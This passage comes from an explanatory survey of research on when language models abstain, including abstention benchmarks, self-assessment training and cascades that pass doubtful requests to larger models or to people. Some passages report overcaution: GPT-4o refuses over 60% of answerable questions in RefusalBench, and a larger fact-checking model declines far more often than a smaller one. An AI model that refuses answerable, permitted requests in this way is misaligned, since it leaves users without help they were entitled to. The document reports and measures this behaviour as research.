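Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from each of four datasets. On average, their first answers were right 59.8% of the time. Second Guess withheld about half of the wrong answers and about 16% of the right ones, and the remaining answers were right 68.4% of the time on average.

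The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one dataset, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option. Adding the option therefore helps mainly because it changes the question slightly, which exposes unstable answers. Some of the instability may come from the order of the options, since the new one was inserted at a random position.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also compared Second Guess with asking the model to check its own answer. Composite risk, which counts wrong answers given and right answers withheld, fell by 10.8 percentage points with Second Guess and by 7.7 with self-checking. However, the composite risk reported for self-checking equals its error rate, which is possible only if self-checking never rejected a right answer in 1,600 questions. That is hard to believe, so the real lead of Second Guess may be larger.

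The method helps less as models improve. The researchers' fitted line implies no benefit once a model answers about 83% of questions correctly, because the correct answers the method withholds then outweigh the mistakes it prevents.

### Predicting success before answering

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) asked models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. The 490 mathematics problems ranged from school exercises to competition questions. Every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate test.

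This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. A model with a 70% chance of solving each problem could reasonably attempt all of them and would still fail 30%. A better test is whether the problems it delegates are the ones it would fail.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried to train this judgement in open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model attempt every training problem five times. A mathematics problem was labelled solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing to solve the problems labelled solvable and to delegate the rest.

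The next table compares the trained decision with other signals for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The score is macro F1 for the two choices, "solve" and "delegate".

| Signal | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| Best untrained score that uses only the question | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability in one answer | 0.76 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 |
| Decision after reinforcement learning | 0.80 |

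Training raised the score only slightly above agreement, but the trained model decided in about 150 tokens, without attempting the problem. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, a probe on the model's reading of the question scored 0.71 and reinforcement learning scored 0.85. Scores on science questions were lower, at 0.57 to 0.69 across six models.

Training a model to judge its ability can also make it worse at the tasks themselves. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the correct label, the models kept on average 34% of their original accuracy in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept essentially all of their original accuracy.

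A model could do well on this task by learning which problems are hard for models in general. To check for this, Yang and colleagues gave the trained models 722 programming problems and compared each model's decisions with its own success rates and with those of an unrelated model. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success after controlling for the other model's success, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with the other model's success after controlling for the model's own. The decisions therefore contain some information about the particular model, though not a lot.

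The labels also set a low bar for "solvable". A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five, so it would still usually fail on the first try at many problems labelled solvable. A bank whose assistant gives each customer one answer would need a stricter label.

### Questions nobody could answer

Even the best model can't reliably answer an in-scope question that is missing a detail or has a false premise, so it has to detect the problem.

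AbstentionBench, whose six scenarios appear in the first section, tests whether models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, including the information needed to answer it. A language model classified whether each of the 20 models had abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

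How often models abstained varied between datasets, from almost always on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same average rate.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

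The reasoning text often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, and sometimes the model invented the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards definite answers. That fits their evidence, since a model trained only on problems with a checkable answer is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem has none. Both reasoning models were early ones, so newer ones may do better. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped, without causing many more wrong refusals.

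### Answering from a flawed document

Many company assistants answer from retrieved documents. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how models respond when those documents contain defects. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested answered correctly, then altered the question or the source text in ways that models and people had checked. For example, an altered document might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Slight alterations left the question answerable, but stronger ones required the model to refuse and give the right reason.

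With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. These figures count a refusal with the wrong reason as a failure, so they understate how often the models noticed a problem. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

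Allowing Claude to reason for up to 4,096 extra tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. The effect of size depended on the model family. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion one, but stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5, up to 72 billion. Training on comparisons of better and worse replies improved refusals in OLMo 2 at every size, which suggests that developers can teach this skill.

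### Does size improve self-knowledge?

Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which found that, with the right prompt, larger models give better calibrated probabilities that their answers are correct. Shen's results show one way calibration can improve without better self-knowledge. Within each family, larger models stated about the same confidence as smaller ones, but their accuracy rose closer to it. On the science questions, Qwen2.5's calibration error fell from 49.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.3 points at 14 billion, while its AUROC improved much less, from 0.52 to 0.66. This explanation may not apply to the 2022 result, which came from different models and a different measure of confidence.

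Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured behaviour instead of confidence. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data, and classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question). Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, but gave wrong answers to many that smaller models or models without that training had avoided. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models didn't reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder.

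One of their measures is the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't correct. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The measure rises from 29% to 88%. If a wrong answer adds 10 penalty points and an avoided question adds 1, the older model is better, with 250 points to the newer model's 355. If a wrong answer adds only 2 points, the newer model is better, with 75 points to the older model's 90.

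Many of the avoidant replies from models without instruction training were text that didn't answer the question, so a fall in avoidance doesn't mean that models lost self-knowledge they once had. Zhou and colleagues found that deliberate admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of avoidance in the instruction-trained models, though not consistently. The study excluded models that use tools or extended reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give anecdotal examples of similar failures in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1.

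A larger model can also decline to answer more often than a smaller one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave models 300 claims with fixed evidence and allowed them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

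These findings are compatible if size mainly improves answers, while training and prompts largely determine how readily a model abstains. A company that switches to a larger model should therefore expect fewer mistakes overall, but needs to measure abstention again.

### Does abstention training teach abstention?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that the benefit over filtering answers by confidence comes mainly from better answers. They compared methods that answered the same share of questions, $c$, and split the error rate among those answers into

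$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. The model then answers 70 questions with 16 mistakes, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects five more of those 70 answers than it makes wrong, 11 mistakes remain and the error rate falls to 16%, even though the choice of which answers to withhold has not improved.

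Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and -1 for a wrong answer. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models abstained on were ones the original models got wrong. Filtering the original models' answers by semantic entropy gave 84.6%, while filtering by average token probability gave only 59.5%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the semantic entropy filter, because its training also improved the answers.

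They then trained models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This method beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, with an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was very slightly better on average.

A separate filter is also easier to adjust, because a developer can choose any share of questions to answer by moving the filter's threshold, without retraining the model. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, a model trained with TruthRL should answer only when its chance of being right is at least $(1+a)/2$, where $a$ is the reward for abstaining. Changing $a$ from -0.5 to 0.5 should therefore raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, but the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

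Training for accuracy can weaken confidence signals. For Llama 3.1 8B, it often made token probability, self-checking and semantic entropy much worse at identifying mistakes. A probe retrained on the newly trained model's hidden states was less affected. A company that fine-tunes its assistant should therefore retrain any probe afterwards and choose its threshold again.

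## Should a small model pass doubtful requests to a larger one?

Passing doubtful requests to a larger model can recover much of the larger model's advantage at a fraction of its cost. This works if the small model has low confidence on the requests it gets wrong and the larger model gets them right, but either condition can fail.

### How a cascade works

Researchers call a system that tries a cheap model first a cascade. It handles each request in four steps:

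1. The small model chooses an intent.
2. A score measures how doubtful that choice is. Low softmax confidence or a large distance from the training requests can serve as the score.
3. If the doubt is below a threshold, the system acts on the small model's choice.
4. Otherwise, it passes the request to a larger model or a person, whose answer replaces the small model's.

Let $d$ be the share of requests passed on, and let $c_S$ and $c_L$ be the costs per request of the small and large models. Every request uses the small model, so

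$$\text{average cost} = c_S + d\,c_L.$$

If $A_S$ is the small model's accuracy on the requests it keeps and $A_L$ is the large model's accuracy on those it receives, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,A_S + d\,A_L.$$

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 requests, of which the small model passes on 30%.

| Right answers | 700 kept | 300 passed on | All 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model alone | 665 | 185 | 850 |
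| Large model alone | 644 | 240 | 884 |
| Cascade | 665 | 240 | 905 |

The cascade is 90.5% accurate (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80). This is better than either model alone because the large model gets 55 more of the passed requests right than the small one would, and the small model gets 21 more of the kept requests right than the large one would.

If 1,000 requests cost $0.01 with the small model and $0.25 with the large one, a cascade that passes 30% of them to the large model costs $0.01 + 0.3 × $0.25, or $0.085. The same formula gives the average delay. If the small model takes 30 milliseconds and the large one takes 1,000, the average is 330 milliseconds, but 70% of customers wait 30 milliseconds and the rest wait 1,030.

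### Mistakes that never reach the larger model

In the example, the small model keeps 35 wrong answers. Even a perfect large model couldn't correct them, so the cascade's accuracy can't exceed 96.5% at this threshold. Out-of-scope requests are a particular danger because a classifier can give them high confidence scores. A cascade that keeps every answer with a confidence above 0.8 would have kept the "bill balance" answer to the question about a water bill's due date.

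When a small model is confidently wrong, a larger model might make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded texts against written criteria using two cheap models that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. They then checked how three general models had graded the cases that the cheap models got most confidently wrong. The general models repeated Jev's wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

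Some of these "mistakes" are matters of opinion, since the human graders often disagreed on the same cases. Still, the overlap left little for a cascade to gain. Cascades that started with Jev and passed cases to low-priced general models mainly reduced cost. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

The overlap between the small and large models' mistakes varies by task and model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 shared only 15 of Jev's 75 mistakes on JudgeBench, another test of judging text. GPT-6 could have corrected the other 60 if Jev's confidence had identified them.

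### A cascade for choosing intents

Arora and colleagues, who compared general models with the small classifier SetFit (discussed earlier), also combined the two. They ran SetFit up to 20 times on each request with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and treated disagreement between the runs about the intent as the sign of doubt. The table shows F1 with 20 runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the larger model.

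| System | Five datasets matching the training data | One mismatched dataset | All six | Average latency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SetFit | 0.698 | 0.459 | 0.658 | 0.03 s |
| Cascade | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.697 | 1.29 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.760 | 0.619 | 0.736 | 2.35 s |

The cascade came within about 2 points of Haiku's F1 on the matching datasets and within about 4 points across all six, at roughly half the latency. On the mismatched dataset, however, the gap was 13 points, and the cascade recovered only about a sixth of Haiku's lead over SetFit, compared with two thirds on the matching datasets. SetFit's dropout runs must often have predicted the same wrong intent, so they did not reveal that the live requests had changed.

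On the gaming chatbot, the cascade scored a higher F1 (0.690) than SetFit alone (0.639) or Haiku alone (0.646), so the two models made different mistakes there and combining them helped.

Computing the doubt score also took time. If each of the 20 SetFit runs took the usual 30 milliseconds, together they took 0.6 seconds, and the remaining time implies that about 30% of requests went to Haiku. Running the 20 as a batch would make the cascade faster.

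### UDRIL and a classifier in daily use

In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a cascade called UDRIL around DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Their company, Telepathy Labs, already used the DistilBERT classifier for tens of thousands of customer interactions a day.

UDRIL measures doubt by reconstruction error. It learns a set of reference embeddings from the training requests, then approximates each new request's embedding as a mixture of them. A large error means the request is unlike the training data. UDRIL then gives Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents, and Llama chooses one of them or "out-of-scope". This avoids the long lists that make general models worse at rejecting requests, but Llama can't choose the right intent if it isn't among the three.

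Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without any real out-of-scope requests. They took five requests per intent and used each one twice. They paired one copy with DistilBERT's top three intents and trained Llama to give the correct label. They paired the other with three randomly chosen wrong intents and trained Llama to answer "out-of-scope". In use, Llama is given the three closest intents, which are probably harder to reject than random ones, so this training may prepare it poorly for near out-of-scope requests.

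They tested UDRIL on 6,492 real customer utterances, which they labelled by hand. The table shows F1 as the system passed on more requests.

| Version of Llama | Few passed on | Moderate number | Many | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.850 |

Without fine-tuning, Llama made the results worse as it received more requests, but fine-tuning fixed this. When every request was passed to Llama, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.403 to 0.698 and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Out-of-scope precision stayed at about 0.51, so nearly half of the rejections were mistakes. The published comparison doesn't include DistilBERT alone, so it's unclear how much the cascade improved on the system customers already had.

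Results on the three HINT3 chatbots show where out-of-scope requests went undetected. The ranges in the next table run from the most sparing threshold to the most generous, and recall is for the most generous.

| Chatbot | Out-of-scope requests passed on | Misclassified in-scope requests passed on | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supplements | 70–96% | 40–88% | 74% |
| Mattresses | 84–98% | 53–87% | 84% |
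| Gaming | 79–98% | 65–97% | 75% |

At the sparing threshold, DistilBERT kept 30% of the supplement shop's out-of-scope requests, which meant answering all of them wrongly. At the generous threshold, it kept only 4%, but Llama wrongly accepted about another 22%. A more cautious threshold therefore couldn't have fixed most of the remaining errors. UDRIL's average F1 on the three chatbots at the generous threshold was 0.761, slightly above the 0.745 that Arora and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Haiku.

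Chen and Wang (2025), in *On Collaborating Small and Large Models For Few-shot Intent Detection*, divide the work similarly for systems with very few labelled requests. Their small model proposes candidate intents with estimates of its uncertainty, and a large model makes the final choice from detailed descriptions. They report better results than competing methods on three datasets, both in choosing intents and in rejecting out-of-scope requests.

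### When the small model is already better

A larger model isn't always more accurate. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to decide from reports of medical trials whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. On 1,218 test questions, its accuracy was 0.927, compared with 0.875 for Gemma 4 31B, a general model that cost about eight times as much to run.

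Li then passed the specialist's least confident answers to Gemma.

| Share passed on | Least confident answers | Random answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| 10% | 0.934 | 0.922 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 30% | 0.897 | 0.911 |
| 50% | 0.877 | 0.901 |

At 10%, the cascade got only eight more questions right than the specialist, which could easily be chance. At 30%, choosing the least confident answers was worse than choosing at random. A formula in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) explains how this can happen. Let $e_S$ and $e_L$ be the error rates of the two models on all requests. Let $D$ be 1 when the system passes a request on, and let $E_S$ and $E_L$ be 1 when the small or large model is wrong. The cascade's error rate is

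$$(1-d)\,e_S + d\,e_L + \mathrm{Cov}(D,E_L) - \mathrm{Cov}(D,E_S).$$

The first two terms give the error rate from passing requests on at random. The covariances measure how strongly each model's mistakes concentrate among the passed requests. A good doubt score picks out many of the small model's mistakes and few of the large model's. At 30% in Li's test, the two covariance terms together added 1.5 percentage points to the error rate, because Gemma's mistakes were more concentrated among the passed questions than the specialist's were.

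Gemma was right on only 37 of the questions that the specialist got wrong, while the specialist was right on 100 that Gemma got wrong. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would score only 0.957. Gemma had no training examples and wasn't allowed to reason, so a stronger or better-prepared general model might correct more of the specialist's errors.

A weaker model can still help if its mistakes differ enough from the first model's. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) tested this in *L2D-Clinical* with learning to defer, which trains a separate model to decide when to hand over. Their deferral model predicts whether a BERT classifier is wrong, using text features, such as length and causal phrases, and the spread of the classifier's probabilities.

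One task was to find sentences that report harmful drug effects. BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, had an F1 of 0.911, compared with 0.765 for GPT-5-nano. BioBERT missed 12% of the harmful effects, while GPT-5-nano missed only 5% but raised many more false alarms. Passing the doubtful sentences, 7% of the total, to GPT-5-nano raised F1 to 0.928, whereas passing on the same share at random lowered it to 0.903. The gain is small in absolute terms, since the accuracy figures imply that mistakes fell from 26 to 21 in 500 sentences.

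On a second task, classifying the outcomes of treatments, GPT-5-nano outperformed the BERT classifier, with an F1 of 0.967 against 0.887. The cascade reached 0.980 and passed 16.8% of cases to GPT-5-nano. A plain confidence threshold reached 0.971 but passed 26.2%. This test probably makes GPT-5-nano look better than it is, because Kondadadi and Ortega kept only cases where GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 had agreed on the label.

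Their rule predicts whether BERT is wrong, but not whether the larger model is right. That would be a serious weakness on Li's questions, where the two models often both did poorly.

### Handing over to a person

Sending doubtful requests to a person can work better than sending them to a larger model when the available models share the same weaknesses. In Li's test, the 80% of answers with the highest confidence had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 7.3% for all answers. A reviewer would have to check the other 20%.

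Some organisations also can't send requests to an outside model, for example because the requests contain medical records. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that stays on the organisation's own computers. A model with 4 billion parameters first answers directly. If a probe on its hidden state predicts that the answer is wrong, the system discards the answer and has the same model reason step by step. If the new answer also looks wrong, the request goes to a person.

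On medical exam questions, with no questions going to a person, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Reason when the direct answer looks wrong | 85.7% | 33.0 s |
| Always reason | 86.2% | 81.0 s |

The model reasoned on 29% of questions. The formula predicts an average time of 9.8 + 0.29 × 81.0, or 33.3 seconds, close to the measured average. When Alkiek and colleagues let the system hand questions to a person, it handed over 8.7% of them, which removed 32% of its wrong answers. These figures imply that the model had correctly answered about half of the questions it handed over.

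On a server with four model sizes, a second probe predicts from the question alone whether each size will succeed, so the system can skip a small model that would probably fail. On the same exam questions, the system was 81.8% accurate, compared with about 70% for two older cascades that took the same time but always tried the smallest model first. The largest model alone was 88.4% accurate but took 2.6 times as long. In the tests with one model, predictions made before answering were less reliable than those made afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.83.

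### When handing over pays

Let $p_S$ and $p_L$ be the chances that the small and large models answer a particular request correctly, and let $L$ be the loss from a wrong answer. If the larger model's extra cost and delay amount to $c$, passing the request on is better than accepting the small model's answer when

$$L\,(p_L - p_S) > c.$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and using the larger model adds 0.5, the larger model must be at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right to justify the handover. The system therefore needs to estimate the larger model's chance of being right as well as the small model's. If those chances are 35% and 30%, the handover only breaks even, and abstaining, with a loss of 1, is far better than accepting either answer.

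In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) give the small model two confidence thresholds. It answers when its confidence is high, passes the request to the large model when its confidence is moderate, and abstains without passing the request on when its confidence is very low. It can abstain for the whole cascade because a request it cannot handle at all is often too hard for the large model as well.

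Across six benchmarks, early abstention cut average cost by 13% and the error rate by 5%, while the share of requests without an answer rose by 4 percentage points. A combined measure of errors, cost and abstentions improved by 2.2% on average but got 2% worse on one set of trivia questions. The method helped most when computing was expensive and the penalty for abstaining was low. In a bank's assistant, the small model could reject questions about sports without passing them to a larger model, but it could also reject unusually worded banking requests that the larger model would have understood.

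The threshold also works only if the doubt scores vary enough. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained their maths answers properly. Each small model stated its confidence. The table gives agreement with expert graders, corrected for chance.

| Small and large model | Share passed on | Small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Cost saved against large |
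|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Gemini cascade recovered about 60% of the larger model's lead, slightly more than the Claude cascade. Burleigh considers it the failure because Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, but its main drawback is that developers can't adjust it much further. Even the strictest threshold short of passing on everything sent only 13% of decisions to the larger model.

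A bank can test whether a cascade is worthwhile by running both models on the same few hundred labelled requests, including unsupported ones from its own logs. Among the requests the small model would pass on, the bank should count the mistakes the larger model corrects and the new ones it introduces. If the larger model corrects 40 and introduces 5, the bank can weigh the 35 extra right answers against the cost and delay. If it corrects 20 and introduces 18, the bank should keep the small model's answers or send the doubtful requests to staff.
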